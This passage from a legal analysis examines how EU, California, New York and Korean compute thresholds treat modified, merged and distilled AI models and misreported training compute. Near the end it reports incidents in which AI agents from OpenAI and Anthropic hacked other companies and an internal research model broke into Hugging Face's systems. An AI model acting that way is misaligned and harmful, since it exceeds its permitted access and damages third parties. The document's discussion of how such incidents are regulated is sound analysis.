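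According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. Cursor would then have used about three times the original model's compute, which is nine times the Commission's limit of one third. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports the quarter as a share of pre-training only. In that case, Cursor's pre-training alone used about three times as much compute as the original's, and its reinforcement learning added to that.

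The commercial relationship does not obviously change who the modifier is. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI's platform under an authorized commercial partnership. Having permission to use the model does not mean that Cursor was working on Moonshot's behalf. Cursor selected the base, designed the training and sold the result under its own name, which suggests that the work was its own. The Commission is concerned with who controlled the weights, even if they were on Fireworks' machines.

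Cursor would therefore probably be the provider of Composer 2 in the EU, assuming the model is general-purpose. Cursor could argue that a specialised coding model is too narrow to qualify. However, the Commission counts code as text, and an agent that writes plans, searches the web and answers questions does more than one task.

It is less certain whether the total exceeds 10^25. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, so training it on 13 trillion tokens would have taken about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. If that was a quarter of the total, Composer 2 would be at about the EU threshold. Moonshot has reported 15.5 trillion tokens for Kimi K2, the model it developed into K2.5, and using that figure instead would bring the total to at least 1.2 × 10^25. These estimates are rough and depend on a rounded public statement that probably did not follow the Commission's counting method. But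 they show that a modifier can plausibly take a model across the EU threshold from a base well below it.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes the newer model as built on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint (saved set of weights) as Composer 2. The compute spent on Composer 2 should count toward Composer 2.5's total if Cursor continued training from Composer 2, but not if it restarted from the Kimi checkpoint, because that compute would not have contributed to Composer 2.5's weights. Knowing the name of the base isn't enough to tell which happened, so a regulator would need the training records.

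### A gap just below one third

Now suppose B is independent and adds only 0.29T to A's 0.9T. B's addition is about 32% of the original compute, just under the limit. Training the finished model took 1.19T in total, or 1.19 × 10^25 operations if T is the EU's threshold, yet each company can give a reason for not notifying.

A can say that its own model stands at 0.9T. Later training would count as part of that model only if A did it or had it done, and B was working for itself. B can say that it is not a provider because it stayed below a third of the original model's compute, and Article 52 places the duty to notify on providers. Under the guidelines, two events trigger a notification: a model reaches 10^25 FLOP, or a modifier uses more than a third of the training compute of a model that already had high-impact capabilities. The second does not apply, because A's model was below the threshold.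 The first seems to apply to the finished model, since its total includes the compute behind the weights B started with, but neither company is clearly a provider who has to report it.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for a modified model when the modification is too small to make the modifier a provider. Orrick reads them as implying that the original provider is responsible. This works badly for a 1.19T model, because A may not know that B has trained the model further, and the Act does not require B to tell it. Orrick suggests that providers write reporting duties and audit rights into their licenses. A commercial license can include such terms, but a company that publishes its weights under an open-source license could lose the Act's open-source exemptions by adding them.

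There are also two arguments for making B responsible. The first is that the Commission's test ultimately depends on whether there was a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and using a third of the original compute is only an indication of such a change. B started with a model that the Act did not presume to carry systemic risk and trained it until the presumption applied. The Commission could reasonably call that a significant change in systemic risk, whatever percentage of the original compute B used.

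B would answer that moving from 0.9T to 1.19T may change the legal category without changing the model much. It could also cite the European Commission's general FAQ, which describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they use more than a third. That wording sounds much more like a firm limit than the guidelines do, but the guidelines are the fuller text and provide for case-by-case assessment.

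The other argument is that Article 3(3) of the Act has no one-third rule, and B has arguably developed a model and placed it on the market under its own name. Orrick similarly points out that the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guidance on product law, suggests that a licensee may be responsible if it sells the modified model under its own name or trademark. The Court of Justice could adopt that view even if the Commission had not.

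B's position is therefore reasonable under the guidelines but not secure under the Act. The Commission could designate the model as carrying systemic risk, but it would still need a provider to hold responsible.

The gap is also fairly small when only one modifier is involved. If the base is at or below T and the modifier adds no more than a third of the base's compute, the finished model cannot exceed about 1.33T. To pass the threshold this way, the base must be above 0.75T. A developer using the gap also has to give its nearly finished model to a company it does not control. If the two agree in advance that B will finish A's model, B looks more like A's contractor, and a court might treat the planned handover as a single transaction.

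The gap may disappear if A keeps its model out of the EU. When the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market, the Commission treats a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU as the model's provider. If B did this with the model it had trained further, it could hardly claim to have only modified someone else's EU model, and it would have good reason to count all 1.19T.

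### A chain of modifiers

More companies could widen the gap. Suppose A's 0.9T model passes through three independent companies, and each adds just under a third. The result depends on what they take a third of. If each company uses the model it received, the total after n companies is just under

0.9T × (4/3)^n

If each uses A's first model, the additions stay the same size, and the total is just under

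0.9T × (1 + n/3)

| Companies that have added training | A third of the model received | A third of A's model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9T | 0.9T |
| One | 1.2T | 1.2T |
| Two | 1.6T | 1.5T |
| Three | 2.13T | 1.8T |
| Three, as a multiple of the base | 2.37 | 2.0 |

The difference grows quickly. After eight companies, the model would have used almost ten times the base compute if each company measured against the model it received, but only about 3.7 times if each measured against A's model.

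The guidelines refer to a third of the compute of "the original model", which more likely means A's model than the model as it was just before the latest modification. The guidelines also refer to an "original provider". If none of the modifiers has exceeded a third, none has become a provider, so A is the only provider in the chain and only its model can be the original provider's model. Once a modifier exceeds a third, it becomes the provider of a modified model, and the next company should probably measure against that one.

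Even if the limit is based on A's model, the chain remains largely possible, because each company compares only its own compute with the limit. The guidelines offer no clear basis for counting the first two companies' compute toward the third's. The chain might stop sooner if a company cannot learn or estimate the original model's compute. That company then uses the fixed limits, and if the original model did not carry systemic risk, 0.3T is far above the limit that applies.

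Orrick notes that the guidelines do not specify whether several small modifications by the same company add up, and advises companies to keep a running total. Adding them up seems right when each step builds on the last. If B adds 0.2T in March and 0.2T in June, it has changed A's model with 0.4T of training, more than a third of 0.9T. If each step counted separately, B could avoid becoming a provider by dividing the same training into smaller steps.

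### California and the "preceding foundation model"

California's SB 53 has no one-third rule. Besides the original training run, it counts modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but it does not specify whether that model has to be the developer's own. That leaves at least three ways to count:

- The whole history counts, because a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of who performed them.
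- The original run counts whoever did it, but later modifications count only if the developer in question made them. This follows the grammar of the clause most closely, since "the developer applies" goes with the modifications.
- Only the developer's own compute counts, because the clause has a single developer in view and the original run is presumably that developer's run.

The choice changes the total for the last company to work on a model.

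| Training | Whole history | Original run plus own modifications | Own compute only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.9T, then B 0.29T | 1.19T | 1.19T | 0.29T |
| A 0.9T, then B 0.7T | 1.6T | 1.6T | 0.7T |
| A 0.9T, then B 0.2T, then C 0.05T | 1.15T | 0.95T | 0.05T |

Leaving out A's run seems wrong when deciding whether something is a frontier model. The legislature wrote "a preceding foundation model", which easily includes a model from another company, and the danger from a model doesn't depend on how many companies trained it. The word "include" also permits counting compute that the clause does not list, such as B's 0.2T in the last row.

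But the duties fall on frontier developers, and the definition of that term favors the narrow count because it covers only a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. B has used 0.7T. It has benefited from A's 0.9T but has not used it in any ordinary sense. On a literal reading, the 1.6T model could be a frontier model even though neither company is a frontier developer.

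A court might try to avoid that result by counting A's compute toward B's total when B builds on A's model. The definition of a frontier developer refers back to the technical specifications for a frontier model, and those include the original training run. This reading is possible, but it stretches the words "the person has used". It would also require B to know A's figure, and SB 53 has no fallback for a company that does not. B therefore has the better textual argument. California's gap is potentially much wider than the EU's, because if only a company's own compute makes it a frontier developer, two independent companies could each contribute up to T to one model.

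Under SB 53, giving a frontier model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. So even if A's base model were above the threshold, giving it to B for further training would not by itself require a transparency report. In the EU, though, the same transfer could count as placing the model on the market.

### Affiliates and contractors in California

Like the Illinois act, SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue to decide whether a frontier developer is a large one. Its definitions of frontier model and frontier developer do not mention affiliates.

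A parent company that trains a model with 0.9T of compute and has its subsidiary train it with another 0.7T could point to that difference. The legislature combined affiliates' revenue but not their compute, which suggests that it did not mean to combine the compute. The group's revenue, even if far above $500 million, would matter only if at least one of the companies was a frontier developer.

The argument is weaker when the parent directs the subsidiary's work. A company can use computing power through someone else, just as it can build an office without employing the builders. If the parent sets the training plan, pays for the chips and receives the model, it is natural to conclude that it has used the full 1.6T. The same reasoning applies to an outside contractor. The state would not need a special rule for affiliates in these cases, but it would have to prove who directed the work.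 If a rule combined affiliates' compute, the state would only have to prove common control. Some proposals would define "developer" more broadly for this reason.

### A fixed limit for modifiers, and the Korean approach

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, addressed modifiers more explicitly. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would have become a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The company that did the fine-tuning would have counted as its developer.

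California's SB 1047 would have set that limit at 0.3T, whatever the size of the base. An EU-style limit of one third would let a modifier add almost 1.7T to a 5T base before becoming responsible for the model. The fixed limit would also have been easier to apply, because a modifier would not have needed to know exactly how much compute the original developer had used.

However, the secondary threshold would not have applied to B in the main example, whether B added 0.29T or 0.7T, because A's 0.9T model was never a covered model. The bill dealt with companies that modified models already above the main threshold. If a split kept the base model just below that threshold, whether the bill covered B's model would have depended on whether that model counted as "trained" with A's operations, which is much the same question that SB 53 leaves open.

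Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, the cumulative total would probably put the 1.19T system above the compute threshold no matter how many companies had contributed. The system would also have to meet the Act's two other criteria, and a regulator would still have to decide which company was responsible. Under a test of substantial modification, like the Commission's test of significant change, the later company is responsible if it has changed the system enough. B could argue that 0.29T of extra training was a modest addition to a finished model. The regulator could reply that this addition took the system over the threshold.

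## Merged models, distilled models and machine-generated training data

A developer can also draw on the training compute of other models by reusing their weights or training on text they generated. The EU counts all the compute behind reused weights. If the developer uses only another model's output, the EU excludes the compute used to train that model. California's statute mentions neither merging nor distillation. A developer who uses 1.6T of compute in total may therefore release a model that counts as anything from 0.35T to 1.6T, depending on the method and the law.

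### Merging in the EU

When a developer combines the weights of several models, the European Commission adds up the compute used to train all of them. If a developer trains four models with 0.4T of compute each and merges them, the merged model counts as 1.6T, and the developer must notify the Commission even though each component was far below the threshold.

The sum is less obvious when the components share some of their training, as they usually must for averaging to work. Suppose the developer trains one base model for 0.3T, copies it four times, and trains each copy for another 0.1T on different data. The developer has performed 0.7T of training in total. Adding up the 0.4T used for each component again gives 1.6T, but this counts the shared 0.3T four times. The guidelines do not address this case. The Act refers to computation "used for its training", and the shared computation was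 performed and used only once, so 0.7T is the better answer.

The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), the draft that the Commission put out for comment in April, covered models created by "combining a number of smaller models", while the final text covers combining weights. The difference could matter for a product that keeps four complete models separate and forwards each question to the most suitable one. Its provider has not combined any weights, and could describe the product as an AI system containing four 0.4T models. That description seems fair, since no single answer draws on more than 0.4T of training.

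A company can also merge models that others trained. If company B merges four published 0.4T models, the result counts as a 1.6T model, because the rule applies regardless of who trained the weights. But B has used almost no compute, so it is far below the one-third limit for modifiers, and it may be unclear who, if anyone, is responsible for notifying the Commission.

The April draft had a rule for a similar problem, which the final guidelines omit. A company that modified a model below the threshold would have taken on the systemic-risk duties if the original compute plus its own exceeded 10^25, provided it knew or could reasonably be expected to know the original figure. The AI Office explained that otherwise nobody would have assessed the modified model's systemic risks. The rule would have made B responsible for the 1.19T model in the previous section, and it could easily have been extended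 to merging.

### Merging in California

Under California's SB 53, merging a model with three others is surely one of the "other material modifications" whose compute counts toward the total, but it is unclear how much compute to attribute to the merge.

On a narrow reading, the developer has modified one 0.4T model by averaging in the weights of three others. Only the computing used for the averaging counts, and that is close to zero. On a broad reading, the modification includes the three trained sets of weights, so the 1.2T used to train them also counts.

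| Reading | First component | Modification | Total | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.4T | Averaging only, about 0 | 0.4T | No |
| Broad | 0.4T | Training of the other three components, 1.2T | 1.6T | Yes |

The broad reading is stronger. The statute's main test is how much computing power trained the model, and the clause on modifications only lists what that quantity must include. Every weight in the merged model is an average of four numbers that training produced, so there is no good reason to count only a quarter of that training. Picking one of four equal components as the original would also be arbitrary.

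The wording gives the narrow reading some support, because training three other models is not something the developer "applies to" the first one. That argument would help a developer who merged old models that had each served a separate product, but it would be much less convincing from one who trained all four in order to merge them.

### Distillation and generated data in the EU

In the teacher-and-student plan, the 1.2T used to train the teacher does not count toward the student's total, because the European Commission excludes the compute used to train "parent" models in distillation. The 0.05T used to generate the training data counts if the data is not publicly accessible. With the 0.35T used to train the student, the total is then 0.4T, well below the threshold.

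The compute for generating text is roughly

2 × (teacher's parameters) × (tokens generated)

because the teacher only passes each token forward and does not adjust its weights. With T at 10^25, a teacher with 100 billion parameters could write 2.5 trillion tokens for 0.05T. A student with 40 billion parameters that trained on all of that text about six times would use about 0.35T.

Those figures assume that the developer keeps everything the teacher generates. Developers often generate far more than they need and select the best, and the European Commission also counts the discarded samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count, because it needed them all to find those ten. A developer who keeps only one token in twenty has to generate 50 trillion tokens to end up with 2.5 trillion. That takes 1.0T and raises the student's total to 1.35T.

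The Commission is less strict about discarded models. If a developer trains ten models and merges the best four, only the compute used to train those four clearly counts. But the developer had to train all ten to find the best four, so leaving out the other six is risky for a developer close to the threshold.

The compute used to generate synthetic data does not count if the data is publicly accessible, because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. That reason makes sense for a developer who collects text from the web, some of it written by AI models, but much less for one who generated the data itself and knows exactly how much compute that took. Read literally, the exclusion would let the developer in the last example reduce its total from 1.35T to 0.35T by publishing its 2.5 trillion tokens. Competitors could then train on the same data, which would deter many companies.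 The Commission could also argue that the exclusion does not apply when the stated reason for it is absent.

The April draft had no exception for public data. It allowed reasonable estimates, because a developer who used someone else's model might not know how much compute it took to generate the data or how many samples were discarded. Even the 30% margin in the final guidelines may be hard to meet when the teacher is another company's closed model, because the student's developer may not know how many parameters the teacher has.

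### A law firm's contrary reading

Not all lawyers have read the guidelines as leaving out the teacher. In Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper advises that anyone who distills or quantizes a model trained with more than 10^23 operations must take the original model's compute into account. (Quantizing means storing each weight with less precision.)

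The official text supports this for quantized models but not for distilled ones. A quantized model keeps the original's weights at lower precision, so the compute used to train them still counts. A distilled model normally has its own weights. For the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, the European Commission counts only the compute used for parameter updates, and training the teacher doesn't update the student's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission explicitly excludes the teacher's training.

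No later revision seems to have changed this. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mentions guidelines issued on 28 April 2026 but describes the same 10^23 criterion. The official publication page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives only the July 2025 date.

The total also depends on how the student is made. Some developers remove parts of the teacher and retrain what remains. That student starts from existing weights, and the Commission counts the compute used to produce them, so the total would be 1.6T. The developer could argue, however, that the exclusion for distillation should take priority.

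### Whether teacher and student are the same model

Excluding the teacher is hard to reconcile with the Commission's broad definition of a model, which covers the provider's own later work, including distillation. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that a provider's own modifications could create a new model under the April draft but cannot under the final text. If the student is a later stage of the teacher, the developer has a single model that passed the threshold before distillation began.

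The guidelines partly address this, because they exclude the teacher's training "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". The sensible reading is that a model's training counts once, as its own, and does not count again when the model also serves as a teacher. The words cannot mean that a model's pre-training stops counting once the model has served as its own teacher, because a developer could then take a 1.2T model, train it briefly on its own outputs, and report a total close to zero.

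Whether the student is a separate model still depends on whether it had a large pre-training run, which the European Commission defines as a foundational run on a large amount of data that builds general capabilities. A student that starts from random weights and gains its general abilities through 0.35T of training seems to have had such a run. The April draft stated that another large pre-training run by the same company produces a distinct model. The final text drops that sentence but keeps the definition of a large pre-training run.

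The student in the example is therefore probably a separate model with a total of 0.4T. It would be harder to argue that a student that received only 0.01T of training is separate, and the Commission might see it as a version of the 1.2T teacher. This result is odd because the student with less training is probably less capable.

A student trained with less than 10^25 can still be subject to the systemic-risk duties. If distillation produced a 0.4T student as capable as the most advanced models, the student would have high-impact capabilities even though the presumption did not apply. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. But the Commission would first have to learn how capable the student was, and the provider of a model below the threshold has no duty to notify it.

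### A teacher that never reaches the market

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe an "Incognito" model that a developer trains above the threshold and never launches, using it only to produce a marketable model below the threshold. They think this route depends heavily on how thoroughly regulators verify compute reports and whether regulators check models that are not deployed externally.

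In the EU, duties may apply to the teacher model even if no customer ever uses it, because the European Commission counts essential internal use as placing a model on the market. Using the teacher seems essential to the final product, the student model, which could not exist in its present form without the data the teacher generated.

The developer would reply that a teacher is a development tool, and that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 weakens that reply because it describes the exception as covering models used solely for those purposes, and adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A recital alone cannot create a duty, so the question remains open, but a developer would take a considerable risk by assuming that an unreleased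 1.2T teacher was exempt.

Unreleased models can also cause harm. Andrš describes how OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI reported that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the incident.

Under California law, a teacher model is a frontier model once its training passes 10^26 operations, whether or not the developer releases it. A large developer must then publish its safety framework and send the state government summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

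Training the student, by contrast, does not change the teacher's weights, so distillation is hard to call a modification of the teacher. The student's own training run took 0.35T. A court might add the 0.05T used to generate data, since the developer used that compute to train the student, but the total would still be far below the threshold. The developer could therefore release the student without a transparency report. The result in Illinois should be similar. South Korea's cumulative count fits merged weights well, but it does not settle whether a teacher's training compute counts toward the student's total.

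### New York's removed clause

New York's original RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model that a developer distilled from one of those at a compute cost above $5 million, however few operations the distilled model's own training used.

If a chip costs $2 per hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, training a teacher that needed 1.2 × 10^26 operations would cost about $167 million, and training the student would cost about $49 million. Both would have been frontier models. At that rate, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so the clause would have covered students above roughly 0.036T.

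The March 2026 amendment replaced the act's definitions with ones close to California's and removed the distillation clause. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she presented the result as building on California's framework to create a common benchmark. The aim of a common benchmark explains why New York rewrote the whole act, but it is not an argument against covering distilled models. Developers who operate in both states now have similar definitions, but New York has lost the only clause in these laws that would have made a student model a frontier model because of its teacher.

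### Should the teacher count?

Pistillo and Villalobos argue that reusing models undermines compute thresholds more generally. Compute spent on an earlier model can replace some of the compute a later one would need, so a developer can reach the capabilities of a model above the threshold while staying below it. This works even if the teacher was also below the threshold. (They wrote before the Commission published its guidelines, so their statement that the AI Act does not address reuse is out of date.)

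They estimate the saving at up to about a factor of ten. They rely on distillation and two techniques from reinforcement learning. In "kickstarting", a trained agent guides a new one, which may then need only about a tenth of the steps to match an agent trained from scratch. "Reincarnation" uses earlier agents to train a new one quickly. It cuts the compute needed to match the earlier agents by a factor of 10 to 15, but the compute needed to surpass them by a factor of only two to five.

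The evidence for a tenfold saving in large language models is weaker than it looks. The results for kickstarting and reincarnation come mostly from agents that play games. Several of the distillation examples show that a student was smaller than its teacher, but not that it was equally capable. TinyBERT, for example, is 7.5 times smaller than BERT, the language model it learned from. In the paper's most relevant comparison, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than ordinary models with the same performance. On that figure, a 0.4T student would perform like a 1.0T model trained from scratch, which is a large saving, but 2.5-fold rather than tenfold.

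Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies. A regulator could cover every derived model whose teacher was above the threshold, or it could lower the threshold for derived models in proportion to the compute that reuse saves. A tenfold saving would lower the threshold to 10^24 in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. They expect this to affect few companies, because fewer than 40 organizations had developed models above 10^24 by the end of 2024.

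One reply is that counting a model's ancestors is impractical. A student model may learn from several teacher models, which had teachers of their own, and its developer may know little about any of them. Text from AI models is also widespread on the web, so almost every new language model has learned something from earlier ones. Pistillo and Villalobos make a similar point about counting all fine-tuning, noting that Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

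Counting the teacher's compute can also put plainly harmless models over the threshold. Suppose a company distills its 1.2 × 10^25-operation teacher into a phone assistant with 3 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens. Training the assistant takes 1.8 × 10^22 operations, less than 0.2% of the EU threshold. If the teacher's compute counted, the assistant would be presumed to carry systemic risk, and so would every other small model distilled from the same teacher.

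That objection is strong against adding the teacher's full compute to each student, and against the first remedy, which has no minimum size for the student. It is much weaker against New York's old clause, because at the prices above the phone assistant would cost about $25,000 to train, far below the clause's $5 million minimum. The second remedy would also exclude the phone assistant, but it would cover a 0.4T student. However, a lower threshold for derived models needs a clear definition of "derived", because a model that took 1% of its training data from another model should hardly face a threshold ten times lower.

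### DeepSeek-V3 and narrow counting

A narrow count of training compute can be accurate and still leave out much of the work behind a model. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had taken 2.788 million chip-hours, which would have cost $5.576 million at $2 an hour. Many news reports treated this as the cost of developing the model, although DeepSeek had stated that the figure covered only the official training of V3, and not earlier research or experiments.

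The figure of 2.788 million chip-hours is plausible for what it covers. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Each chip would therefore have averaged about 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly a third of its rated speed for 16-bit numbers.

DeepSeek also generated some of V3's fine-tuning data with an internal version of R1, a reasoning model it released the following month. The $5.576 million figure for V3 excludes the cost of developing R1, as well as the cost of research that would count under Casper, Bailey and Schreier's accounting principles.

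The EU's count would include little more than DeepSeek's. It would include the 3.3 × 10^24 operations and the compute used to run R1, but not the compute used to train R1 as a teacher or for exploratory research. Running R1 probably added little. If DeepSeek generated ten attempts of 5,000 tokens for each of 1.5 million examples, and R1 used as many parameters per token as V3, running R1 would have taken about 5.6 × 10^21 operations, or 0.2% of the total.

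## When splitting becomes misreporting

A developer can split a training run so that no duty to report arises. The AI laws of the EU, California and New York set no penalty for this, and wanting to stay below the threshold does not make it unlawful. But a developer that fails to report after a duty has arisen, or makes a false or misleading statement, can be fined, and lying to a US federal agency can lead to prison.

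### Which laws ask for a compute figure

A developer that stays silent about its compute is misreporting only if it has a duty to disclose it. Of these laws, only the EU's requires developers to tell a regulator how much compute they used to train a model. Above 10^25 operations, the provider must include the figure in its notification. Below that, it doesn't have to report the figure unless asked, but it normally has to record its computational resources in its technical documentation. *Article 91* of the EU law lets the European Commission demand that documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Providers of open-source models below the threshold are exempt from the documentation duty, but the Commission could still ask them for the compute figure.

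California's SB 53 requires a transparency report with the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, but not its training compute. A developer that believes it is below 10^26 operations files nothing, so the state receives no figure it could use to check that belief.

New York's amended RAISE Act copies that report and adds a disclosure statement for large frontier developers. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The new office that will run the law can ask for more information in the statement and create further reporting duties, so New York could demand a compute figure without new legislation. But if only large frontier developers had to supply it, a company that wrongly placed itself below the threshold would still send nothing.

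No general US federal rule appears to require developers to report the figure either, since Executive Order 14110 was revoked and the reporting rule proposed under it never became final. A developer can choose whether to publish the figure, for example in a model's technical notes, but publishing a false one can break laws that aren't specific to AI, such as those against deceiving customers or investors.

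### Failing to report

In the EU, a provider that fails to notify can be fined even if it didn't mean to break the law, because the European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for infringements committed "intentionally or negligently". So a company could be fined if it trains a model with 0.9T of compute and later with another 0.7T, and carelessly reports neither phase because each is below the threshold T.

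A provider that fails to notify when required can also breach other duties, because the European Commission treats the systemic-risk duties as applying from the moment the model crossed the threshold. A provider that stays silent for a year may therefore also have gone a year without the required risk assessments. The treatment is more lenient when the Commission designates a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, since the duties then start only when the provider learns of the decision.

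A provider that fails to notify is unlikely to avoid a fine by waiting. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the European Commission five years to impose a fine, but for continuing conduct that period starts only when the conduct ends. Failing to notify is probably continuing conduct, because the provider could end it on any day by sending the notification. A request for information restarts the five-year period, normally up to a limit of ten years.

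SB 53 doesn't specify a mental state for failing to publish a required document, so the state would not have to prove that the failure was intentional or careless. But the law's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A small company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model and releases it without a transparency report violates the statute but faces no fine under it. The state might still sue under its unfair-competition law, which covers business practices that violate other statutes.

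Large developers that split later training phases also risk breaking their own safety frameworks. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, these frameworks must explain how the developer decides when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. Suppose a company's framework requires a new report after any further training above 0.1T, and the company divides 0.7T into eight updates to avoid reporting. The company may have broken its framework, which is itself a violation.

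### False and misleading statements

The EU's rule covers information that is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. If the Commission asks how much compute a model took, an answer of "0.7T" may be true of the second phase but is misleading about the whole model. Lawyers may answer for a provider, but the provider stays fully responsible for what they send.

California's ban is narrower, covering materially false or misleading statements only about catastrophic risk, including how a frontier developer manages it, and, for large developers, about compliance with the framework. A false compute figure does not obviously fit either category. The attorney general could argue that a large developer implies the framework does not apply when it wrongly describes a model as below the threshold, but a court might find that too indirect.

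California's ban exempts a developer's statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement is not protected. New York's ban has the same wording and exemption. New York's general criminal law also punishes people who knowingly file false documents with a public office, and a disclosure statement could be one of those documents.

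The main federal provision, 18 U.S.C. 1001, punishes anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. A statement is material if it could naturally influence the agency's decision. Since 2014, the Justice Department has accepted that "willfully" means the speaker knew the conduct was unlawful. The statute applies even when the agency had no right to an answer. A developer that volunteers a figure of 9 × 10^25 to a federal agency testing its model, knowing that the true figure is 1.6 × 10^26, could be prosecuted. The statute would not normally cover the same lie in a letter to a California state agency.

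Section 1001 also covers concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", but courts generally apply this only when there was a legal duty to disclose the fact. As long as no federal rule requires disclosure of a compute figure, merely withholding it should not be a crime under this provision.

| Law | What it punishes | Mental state | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Failing to notify or to answer a request; incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | Intention or negligence | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
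| California, SB 53 | Missing documents or incident reports; materially false statements about catastrophic risk or the framework; breaking the framework | None stated, but a statement that was honest and reasonable is exempt | $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same | The same | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, for large frontier developers only |
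| New York, disclosure statement | A missing statement, or false information in it | None stated | $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the regulator's costs |
| 18 U.S.C. 1001 | False statements to the federal government, and concealment where there is a duty to disclose | Knowing and willful | Usually five years in prison, plus a fine |

A provider with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million for a single violation in California. The California maximum is about 0.6% of the $167 million it would cost to train the 1.2T teacher in the previous section. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* notes that New York's original act had set its maximums ten times higher, at $10 million and $30 million.

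### Enforcement so far

No regulator appears to have penalized a developer for misreporting training compute. But the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than thirty providers and covered safety, copyright and transparency.

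The first investigations are about what models did during testing. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported an AI Office inquiry. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, described its targets as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked other companies. She noted that lawyers disagree over whether the Act covers such incidents. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

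California has investigated similar events and gone to court over them. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena for information from OpenAI at the end of September. The state sued in November, and the department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Neither announcement presents compute as the issue, but the subpoena shows how the state could obtain training records that SB 53 does not require anyone to file.

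### The criminal line in tax law

US tax law distinguishes more sharply than these AI laws between failing to report and trying to deceive. Under 26 U.S.C. 7201, willfully attempting to evade a tax is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. The government must prove that the person owed tax, acted willfully, and took an active step to evade it. Willfully failing to file a return is only a misdemeanor, punishable by up to one year in prison.

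The requirement of an active step comes from *Spies v. United States* (1943). Spies had neither filed a return nor paid his tax, and the trial judge had let the jury convict him of the felony on those failures alone. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, reasoning that Congress had already made each failure a misdemeanor, so the felony had to require something more. The Court's examples of an active step included keeping two sets of books, making false invoices, destroying records, hiding assets, and running one's affairs to avoid creating the usual records.

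Section 7201 covers only taxes, so none of this applies directly to compute, but as an analogy it distinguishes a split training run from a disguised one. Training openly at two sites would not mislead anyone, but a sham contract that presents a subsidiary as an independent company would. It might also be misleading if a developer stopped recording chip use just before a model reached the threshold.

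*Cheek v. United States* (1991) addressed when a tax violation is willful. Cheek, an airline pilot, had stopped filing tax returns and said he sincerely believed that wages were not income. The trial judge told the jury that a mistaken belief was a defense only if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that a person who truly misunderstands a tax duty does not violate it willfully, however unreasonable the misunderstanding. But it also held that Cheek's claim that the tax laws were unconstitutional was no defense, because a person who makes that claim knows what the law requires and rejects it. A jury convicted him again at a second trial.

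Suppose a developer sincerely believes that a three-month pause resets the compute count. Under the rule in *Cheek*, that belief would be a defense to a charge of willful evasion. It would not prevent a fine in the EU, because a company that trains a model at this scale without reading the Commission's guidelines is probably negligent. The missing transparency report would be a violation in California whatever the developer believed.

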